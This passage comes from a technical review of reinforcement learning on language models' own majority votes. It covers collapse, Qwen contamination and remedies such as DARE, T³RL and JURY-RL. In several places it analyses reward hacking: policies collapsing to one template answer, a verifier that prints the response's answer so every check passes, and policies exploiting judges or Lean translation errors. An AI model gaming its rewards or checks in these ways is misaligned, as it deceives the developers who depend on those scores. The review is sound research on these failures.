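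Another of their experiments did use votes. They selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer received more than 40% of 64 votes, then trained on groups of eight responses. In a few early steps, one or two majority answers were correct, and after step 100 none were. Accuracy still rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems not used for training.

Training on a wrong vote may still improve a model because the vote penalises some responses that are even worse. In the training runs in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a response without a readable answer earned 0 from both the vote and the answer key. In the run on reference answers, the share of readable responses rose from 67% to 84% within eight steps. Finishing the solution and boxing the answer helps on every question, so it is part of the direction that all the gradients share. It is unclear how much of that direction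 consists of such habits rather than better mathematics.

Transfer between problems also occurs with verified rewards. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on problems similar to a benchmark's questions, with checked answers as the reward. Although they removed overlaps with the benchmarks, the model's single-response accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 69.6% to 85.1%. Across their mathematics and science tests, its single-response accuracy ended above its majority-vote accuracy before training. They also worried that the model may only have learned the expected format, so they calculated a lower bound on the improvement in reasoning itself and found it substantial.

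### Qwen models and random rewards

A serious objection is that Qwen models sometimes improve even when the reward carries no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, cites an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Zuo and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH-500 when they reported their 36.7-point gain, so the vote may not account for all of that gain.

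One proposed cause is contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems before it was trained with rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench problems, which were released after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate was zero.

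Wu and colleagues also trained models only on wrong votes, rewarding responses that matched an incorrect majority answer. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, but it did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. On newly generated arithmetic problems that neither model could have seen, correct rewards produced steady gains, while random and wrong-majority rewards produced at most small, unstable ones. The correct reward in this test gave partial credit for close answers, so it was more informative as well as more accurate. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that wrong votes alone teach a model much mathematics.

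Clipping may also contribute. With random rewards, updates that raise and lower a token's probability should cancel on average, but GRPO stops raising the probability once it is 20% above its old value and stops lowering it once it is 20% below. A token that starts at 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping can limit decreases in its probability but not increases. Wu and colleagues argue that this reinforces outputs the model already gives high probability, including memorised answers.

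Neither explanation has settled the matter. *Checking the Checkers* mentions work in which the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal and some non-Qwen models also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. The results also depend on the training prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math improves when trained with random rewards on mathematics prompts, but when trained on general chat prompts it barely improves on MATH and gets worse on AMC.

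The objection affects some of the evidence more than the rest. It does not explain the gradient measurements, where a random reward had no consistent direction and two of the five models were Llamas. It also does not easily explain Zuo and colleagues' gains on other model families. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, and Mistral-Nemo from 40.8% to 51.0%, although both were trained on the test questions. Llama gains were smaller in experiments that kept training and test questions separate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* calculates from Zhao and colleagues' results that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on two benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 59.1% when trained with votes, and to 60.4% when trained with reference answers.

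The repaired majorities are more open to doubt because they come from a Qwen model on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Qwen3 as well. An equally long run on random rewards would show how many of the 13 repairs would happen without votes, but the paper doesn't include one. The transfer experiments by He and colleagues have the same weakness.

### Where the two training runs separate

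The training results in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* come from one model and runs of 26 steps, and most of the analysis stops at step 20. Up to that point, the errors stayed nearly unrelated across questions, but training on reference answers worked better.

| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base | Before training | Vote, step 20 | Reference answers, step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy over 64 samples | 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |
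| Gain in single-response accuracy | – | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |

Training on the vote produced about 90% of the gain in single-response accuracy but only a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Majority accuracy is the better test of new ability, because a model can raise its single-response accuracy just by giving its most common answer more often. Majority accuracy on held-out problems rose by 2.5 points, far less than the 18.8 points that Zuo and colleagues got by training a different model on the test questions. Nearly all of the 2.5 points came from the 134 hardest problems.

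If ordinary noise had caused the gap between training on votes and training on reference answers, larger batches should have closed it. With the batch doubled to 512 questions in the paper's test, reference answers were still ahead after 10 steps, by 58.2% to 54.5% on the hardest problems, though the uncertainty was large enough to include no difference. During the main run, the vote reward also drifted away from accuracy on the training questions, even while the model was still improving. The reward was 9 percentage points higher than accuracy at the start and 15 points higher at the end, while under training on reference answers the difference stayed at 9 to 10 points.

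### From early gains to later collapse

Twenty steps in this experiment meant 40 weight updates and 5,120 questions, each used once. Most collapses on larger question sets came after hundreds of updates. Other models can collapse sooner. When He and colleagues trained models on votes, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200.

Training length alone doesn't explain a collapse, because errors that remained unrelated would keep cancelling. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* therefore compared the errors from steps 3 to 11 with one another. Their average cosine similarity was 0.030, against 0.400 for the gold updates and 0.001 for a random reward. Over $T$ steps, the accumulated error grew roughly as $T^{0.59}$, slightly faster than a random walk in the same data ($T^{0.54}$) but slower than the sum of the gold updates ($T^{0.76}$).

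The formula for sums applies to steps as well as to questions. With a cosine of 0.03, the errors start to reinforce each other noticeably after about 33 steps. If both cosines stayed constant and each error were as long as the gold update at the same step, the accumulated error would settle at about 27% of the accumulated gold update. The measured errors were shorter than the gold updates. Extrapolating from the short run in this way gives a lasting deviation from training on reference answers, but no collapse. Collapse would require the errors to become more alike or the useful updates to run out.

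Both can happen in a longer run. As the model settles on its answers, unanimous groups stop contributing, and the questions on which its answers still differ are often those where its votes are least reliable. A habit such as answering 0 to everything also produces errors in the same direction on every question. In the theory of many-question training, such a habit starts from a tiny imbalance and grows exponentially. A shift that grows 100-fold over 500 updates grows by only 45% in the first 40, so it could easily go unnoticed in measurements taken then.

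*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also warns against reusing questions, because their errors then repeat instead of cancelling. If each question produced the same error every time, 31 passes through a set would accumulate $\sqrt{31}$, or 5.6, times as much error as one pass through a set 31 times as large. But repetition is neither necessary nor sufficient for collapse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B declined on DAPO before finishing one pass, while He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 passes over 32 problems without a collapse. Its KL divergence from the initial model reached only 0.057, about half that of a run on 512 problems, which did collapse. Errors shared across questions fit both cases better, because a shared error has little time to grow on a small set.

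## What slows or stops the drift

Stopping training early or using few questions limits the drift without changing the reward. Other remedies change how votes turn into rewards, add a second wording of the question or a second model, or use an outside program to decide which answers are correct. With several of these, the policy can again learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes, a problem that plain vote counting avoids.

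### Stopping early and staying close

Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a cluster reward, which scores each response by the share of sampled responses that give the same answer. Accuracy on GSM8K was 75.0% at update 60 and 71.8% at update 120, then fell to 0.0% by update 140. Similar training on reference answers ended at 73.2%, so stopping the cluster-reward run at update 60 would have done at least as well on this test without needing reference answers.

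It is hard to know when to stop training. In this run, entropy and response length rose only after the collapse, so a developer watching them would have had no warning. When the same model was trained with self-certainty as the reward, entropy fell before accuracy did. The useful warning sign therefore depends on the reward, and a developer can't be sure in advance which measure to watch.

A small set of labelled questions would solve most of this problem. With 200 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point drop. The labels only determine when training ends and never enter the reward, so the policy has little chance to exploit them.

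Keeping the training set small also works, as it did for He and colleagues, but it leaves the model fewer problems to learn from. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy is less practical, because the usual coefficient is about a hundred times too small to guarantee a single stable outcome in the two-answer model. Freezing the labels removes the feedback, but the labels become outdated. None of these limits adds a new neural scorer that the policy could learn to exploit, but all of them restrict useful learning.

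### Paying for minority answers

TTRL-Guard gives a small reward to strong runners-up. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, go further and reward every answer according to how often the model gives it and how confidently it writes the responses. If $n_a$ of $M$ responses end in answer $a$, and the average entropy of their next-token distributions is $u_a$, the answer's weight is

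$$\hat p(a) = \frac{n_a/u_a}{\sum_b n_b/u_b},$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reward adds a bonus for answers that are rare but confident:

$$r(a) = \hat p(a) + \alpha\Big(1-\frac{n_a}{M}\Big)(1-u_a).$$

Their method, DARE, also discards answers whose weight falls below a threshold and recalculates the rest.

If all the answers have the same entropy $u$, the bonus has no effect under GRPO. The reward is then $\alpha(1-u)$ plus a positive multiple of the vote share, and GRPO's advantages do not change when every reward is shifted or rescaled in the same way. Minority answers gain on the most common answer only if the model writes them with lower entropy. The table shows this for the 8-response example, without the bonus or the threshold.

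| Reward | 42 (five responses) | 36 (two) | 40 (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| DARE, equal entropy | +0.76 | −1.07 | −1.68 |
| DARE, entropy 0.05 for the response ending in 40 and 0.5 for the rest | +0.05 | −1.24 | +2.21 |

In the last row, a single response earns the largest advantage because its text is easy to predict. It also has the highest weight, so the threshold would not remove it. This helps if the response is right and the majority is wrong, but it loses the vote's protection against lone odd answers. Repetitive text could also be rewarded this way, as it was under entropy rewards.

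Like Zuo and colleagues, Du and colleagues trained on the benchmark questions themselves. Compared with the plain vote, DARE raised the average score over five benchmarks by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 2.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 15.8% to 19.8%, or about one more problem out of 30. Models trained with DARE on one benchmark typically also scored 2 to 5 points higher on the others than models trained with the plain vote.

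These gains don't establish that DARE prevents a later collapse. Du and colleagues assume in their theoretical argument for DARE that more probable answers are more likely to be correct. That assumption fails on exactly the questions where the plain vote does harm.

### Combining agreement with confidence

Joarder and colleagues give each response a cluster reward and a self-certainty reward, normalise each reward separately within the group, and then average the two results. Separate normalisation matters because the two rewards have very different scales. When they added the raw rewards before normalising, self-certainty dominated the update by roughly a factor of ten.

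Combining the two rewards blocks the simplest exploit of each. Nearly random text followed by a popular answer earns the full cluster reward but little confidence reward, while a confident template that never reaches an answer loses the cluster reward. With the combined reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% until update 200. It then fell to 56.6% at update 240 and to 1.1% at update 260, and the responses turned into short templates.

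A short template that always ends in the same answer satisfies both rewards, so this kind of failure was always possible. Normalising the two rewards separately may also have contributed. Once all the answers in a group agree, the cluster rewards are equal and contribute nothing, so self-certainty is the only signal left. The combined method then becomes confidence training, which had already failed on its own.

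To prevent this late failure, Joarder and colleagues add a penalty called KL-Cov. It applies to the 2% of tokens whose probability and advantage are most strongly high together or low together. Training on these tokens reduces entropy fastest, so the penalty discourages their probabilities from moving away from those of the policy that generated the current batch. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model retained at the end of training.

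| Model | Updates | GSM8K, self-certainty | GSM8K, both rewards and KL-Cov | MATH-500, both rewards and KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 0% | 88.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 0% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 0% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 80.9% | 97.8% | 95.8% |

Among the methods compared here, combining both rewards with KL-Cov gave the longest stable training without an external anchor. The combination helps stability more than accuracy. At update 160, the smallest model trained this way scored 68.3% on GSM8K, below the 75.0% reached with the cluster reward alone at update 60.

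The role of KL-Cov is less certain. Changing its strength by a factor of 200 made almost no difference, which is odd if it prevents collapse. The penalty's reference policy moves with the policy being trained, so the penalty can slow the drift but doesn't hold the policy near its starting point. If training uses each batch for only one update, the two policies are still identical when the program computes the penalty, and in standard software its gradient is zero. Each configuration was run only once, so chance could also explain part of the difference between runs with and without KL-Cov.

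### An entropy bonus for the whole batch

When a model collapses to one answer, the distribution of its answers across questions has low entropy. Ding therefore adds a bonus for the entropy of that distribution. The bonus is highest when each answer appears equally often in the batch, even if the model is certain of its answer to every question.

A short calculation shows how this works in the two-answer model. Suppose half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, and let $p$ be the probability of each question's leading answer. A shift $w$ shared by all questions moves the average probability of + away from one half by $p(1-p)\,w$, and the entropy bonus pushes it back. With a bonus of weight $b$, the growth rate of the shift changes from $F'$ to

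$$F' - 4b\,[p(1-p)]^2.$$

The shift stops growing if

$$b \ge \frac{\tfrac12-6q^2}{1-4q^2}, \qquad q = p-\tfrac12.$$

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of one half at $p=\tfrac12$, so a weight of one half is always enough. This agrees with the upper limit that Ding derives and confirms in simulations and in a small Transformer. For questions with an initial lean of 0.5 in log-odds, a weight of 0.44 is enough.

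The bonus stops only shifts that change the overall balance between the two answers. Suppose half the questions are about physics and half about chemistry. If the model answers + to all the physics questions and − to all the chemistry questions, the two answers are equally common and the bonus is at its maximum. Ding found an instability of this general kind in the Transformer. After the bonus stabilised the shift towards a single answer, the network drifted along another shared direction and still lost its accuracy.

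A developer could add a bonus for varied answers within each topic, but a policy can group questions in ways the developer didn't anticipate, such as by length or wording. The bonus also ignores correctness, so varied wrong answers earn as much as varied right ones. Correct answers to real mathematics and science questions aren't all equally common, so a strong bonus would penalise a model for giving them at their true frequencies.

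### Asking again in other words

Co-rewarding, as Chen and colleagues describe it, rephrases each question, samples responses to both versions and takes a majority vote on each. The majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. If the wording of one version leads the model to a wrong answer, the other version may not, and the model then gets no reward for the mistake.

Many mistakes don't depend on how a question is worded. A model that has learned a wrong formula will apply it to both versions of a question. A model that answers 0 to everything gives 0 to both and gets the full reward, so collapse to one answer remains a fixed point. Chen and colleagues therefore judge that rewarding agreement between answers to rephrased questions usually delays reward hacking without eliminating it.

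Their measurements show no consistent gain over the plain vote. They trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code and general ability. Co-rewarding scored 2.1 points higher than the vote with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 0.4 points lower with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.2 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B. In Du and colleagues' comparison, where the models trained on the test questions, Co-rewarding scored about 0.9 points lower with both models.

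Separate models should share fewer errors, but the number of models matters less than how much their errors overlap. Suppose three models each choose between two answers and are each wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 21.6%, and adding more such models would bring this close to zero. If all the models are wrong on the same 20% of questions and their other errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong on 23.4%, and adding more such models can't bring this below 20%. A small ensemble can therefore be almost as accurate as an independent one even when voting can't remove most of its errors.

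RLER uses an ensemble of models to counter the bias of a model scoring its own responses. Its reported result is 3.6% below that of training on verified rewards. That is encouraging for average performance, but an average score doesn't show whether the models in the ensemble share the remaining errors. Models trained on similar web text, or fine-tuned on one another's outputs, probably have many errors in common.

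A second model's role also affects whether a policy can fool it. Chen and colleagues used the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge, which read the policy's responses and decided whether they were correct, and as a teacher, which solved each problem itself and supplied an answer to compare with the policy's.

| Role of the larger model | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
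|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Teacher | 35.1 | 32.0 | 41.8 |

The teacher's answers led to slightly better average scores on all three models. These answers can still be wrong, but the policy can't cause new mistakes in them because the teacher never reads the policy's text. A judge does read that text, so the policy can influence the judge's mistakes.

### Checking answers by running code

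A check outside the model can add information that counting the model's answers cannot. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes T³RL, which uses a Python interpreter to weight each response's vote. A language model acting as the verifier reads the problem and one response, then writes a short program to recompute the answer. The interpreter runs the program, and if the output matches the response's final answer, the response counts as verified and typically gets five votes instead of one.

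In the 8-response example, if both responses ending in 36 pass the check and none of the five ending in 42 does, 36 wins by ten votes to five. If one response ending in 42 also passes, 36 still wins by ten to nine, but if two pass, 42 wins. The vote can correct a common wrong answer, and a single faulty check rarely decides the result.

T³RL scored higher than the plain vote in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks, by an average of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The check changed the winning answer on only 5.4% of questions in AIME 2024, 10.8% in AMC and 12.9% in MATH-500.

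The gain doesn't seem to come from a stronger model passing on its knowledge of mathematics. The external verifier scored only 1.7% on AIME when it had to solve the problems itself. The paper also let the policy act as its own verifier, with the interpreter still running the code:

| AIME 2024 accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 15.8% | 13.3% | 36.4% |
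| Policy as verifier | 16.7% | 16.9% | 39.8% |
| Separate verifier | 20.8% | 17.1% | 40.0% |

Self-verification can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes effort, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check them is easy. Work by He and colleagues explored self-verification for this reason and found what they consider preliminary evidence that it can escape the limits of confidence-based rewards. It protects better against drift when an interpreter does the checking, because the interpreter multiplies the same way throughout training, while a policy that judges its own work in words can learn to approve everything.

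Even with an interpreter, a model has to translate the problem into code. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters often ignored its instructions not to trust the response or print a fixed value. It wrote a program that just printed the response's answer, so the check passed whether the answer was right or wrong. At other times its code didn't run. With this verifier, average accuracy for a model of the same size fell to 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for the plain vote.

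A policy could learn to encourage such copying, because the verifier reads the policy's reasoning. Capping the weight of a verified response reduces the damage. On AIME 2024, the leading answer started with 16.6% of the responses, or about 11 of 64. If none of those 11 passed verification and each verified response counted as five votes, three responses that shared another answer and fooled the verifier would outvote them. If only verified responses counted, one would be enough. In the paper's tests, moderate weights worked better than discarding unverified responses, mainly because the verifier was right only about 73% of the time.

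The benefit was much larger when the tool could check the whole problem. On logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, the verifier translated the policy's solutions into constraints, and the Z3 solver checked them. Training with T³RL raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while training on the plain vote lowered it to 48.6%.

### JURY-RL: from vote to proof

Chen and colleagues use a stricter check in JURY-RL. The vote only nominates an answer, and a proof decides whether it earns the reward. The proof has to pass Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical argument. One training step on a question works as follows:

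1. The policy writes eight responses, and the program takes the most frequent answer as the candidate.
2. A language model translates the question and the candidate into a formal statement in Lean, making up to eight attempts.
3. A second model compares the translations with the original and selects one that appears to have the same meaning.
4. A third model tries up to 16 times to write a proof, and Lean checks each attempt.
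5. If a proof passes, every response with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and all the others get 0. If none does, a fallback reward applies.

Checking only the most common answer to each question saves computation, but it means a correct minority answer cannot earn the proof-based reward. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in 7.6% of groups at the start, rose to 9.3% and then fell to 5.4%. Checking the top two or three answers made no visible difference to final accuracy, because most groups with a wrong leading answer contained no correct response.

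A candidate answer without a proof may still be right, since the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. Rewarding it anyway would be a return to the plain vote, while giving every response 0 would remove the training signal. The fallback, called ResZero, instead takes a second vote among the responses that disagreed with the candidate.

Let $\alpha$ now be the candidate's share of the votes. For each dissenting response, $z_i$ is the fraction of the *other* dissenters who gave the same answer, and $\bar u$ is the average of these fractions. The rewards are

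$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the candidate answer,}\\ \alpha\,(z_i-\bar u) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer,}\end{cases}$$

with $c = 0.01$. They always add up to zero. If no proof is found for 42 in the 8-response example, they are:

| Final answer | Responses | Fallback reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5 | −0.002 | −0.03 |
| 36 | 2 | +0.108 | +1.20 |
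| 40 | 1 | −0.204 | −2.26 |

The update hardly penalises the candidate here and mainly strengthens the runner-up and weakens the answer that only one response gave. If all the dissenters give the same answer, however, only two reward values remain, and GRPO rescales them to the same two numbers whatever the size of $c$. A vote of 7 to 1 without a proof then gives the dissenter +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, whereas the plain vote would give these values with opposite signs.

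Nothing in the fallback shows that the runner-up is correct, and usually it isn't. The fallback probably helps by preserving several candidate answers until the policy proposes one that Lean can verify. The number of different answers per problem stayed high under JURY-RL but dropped quickly under the vote. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, the share of groups that needed the fallback fell from 47.0% to 29.3% by checkpoint 400.

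### How much the proof improves training

The table gives Chen and colleagues' average scores over nine benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Plain vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof; otherwise reward the vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof; otherwise reward one answer at random | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
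| Proof; otherwise no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof; otherwise ResZero (JURY-RL) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL roughly matched training on reference answers and beat the plain vote on all three models. Without ResZero, the proof clearly improved results only on the two Qwen models. JURY-RL also did better than training on reference answers when the model had several attempts at each mathematics problem. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved an average of 59.4% of problems at least once with JURY-RL, against 55.4% with reference answers, and the other two models had smaller gains.

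The third row shows a problem with the comparison. If the program rewards the majority answer whether or not a proof exists, the proof has no effect on the reward, and the method is identical to the plain vote according to Chen and colleagues' own formula. Yet it scored 7.3 points lower than the plain vote on average for Qwen2.5-7B, and on AIME 2024 it scored 0% while the plain vote scored 11.3%.

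Chen and colleagues interpret the lower score as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse. A simpler explanation is that they trained on the plain vote twice and one run collapsed further than the other. Runs with identical settings sometimes diverged in Ding's simulations too. An unreported difference in the implementation could also explain the lower score.

This makes the size of JURY-RL's advantage uncertain. Chen and colleagues' margins of error cover the evaluation of a trained model, but not differences between training runs. On Qwen2.5-7B, JURY-RL's 2.5-point lead over the vote is much smaller than the difference between the two apparently equivalent runs. There is stronger evidence that JURY-RL does better at all, since it scored higher than both runs on every model.

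The checks also take time. A step that took about 100 seconds with reference answers needed another 200 seconds for verification when every answer was new. Later steps were faster because the program reused stored results.

### Fixed errors in the anchor

Lean's own proof check is extremely reliable, but language models write the statement it checks. On the training questions, the whole pipeline accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to translation. On two outside tests, between 18% and 20% of the translations that the consistency checker approved were unfaithful to the original problem.

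If the translator produces nothing that Lean can read, there is no proof and the fallback applies. This happened on a third of the AIME 2025 problems, so the anchor is weakest on hard questions. If Lean can read the translation but it means something different from the original, Lean can correctly prove the mistranslated statement, and a wrong answer then gets the full reward.

The Qwen2.5-7B run gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Its majority was correct in 50.9% of groups at the start and 67.9% at checkpoint 400. If the pipeline accepted 88% of correct answers throughout, the remaining acceptances must have been wrong:

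| Share of groups | Start | Checkpoint 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer accepted | 53.0% | 70.7% |
| Accepted and correct | 44.8% | 59.8% |
| Accepted but wrong | 8.2% | 10.9% |

The plain vote would have rewarded a wrong answer in 49.1% of groups at the start, so the proof removed about five-sixths of the false rewards. By the end, about 34% of the wrong majorities passed the check, up from 17% at the start. A rise is expected with a fixed scorer, because training corrects the mistakes that the pipeline catches and reinforces the ones it misses. The increase isn't certain, though, because the pipeline may have become better at accepting correct answers. If it accepted 95% of them at checkpoint 400, the final figure would be 19%.

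This pipeline is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model. The method submits only the question and the final answer for proof, so elaborate wording in the reasoning has no effect. A wrong answer must also win the vote before the pipeline checks it. Answering 0 to every question no longer earns the full reward, because Lean would have to accept 0 each time.

But translation errors can be systematic. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, and so does dividing by 0. A translator that often chose the wrong type of number could therefore make 0 a provable answer to many unrelated questions. Such errors would not cancel in a large batch, because they would all push the policy towards the same wrong answer.
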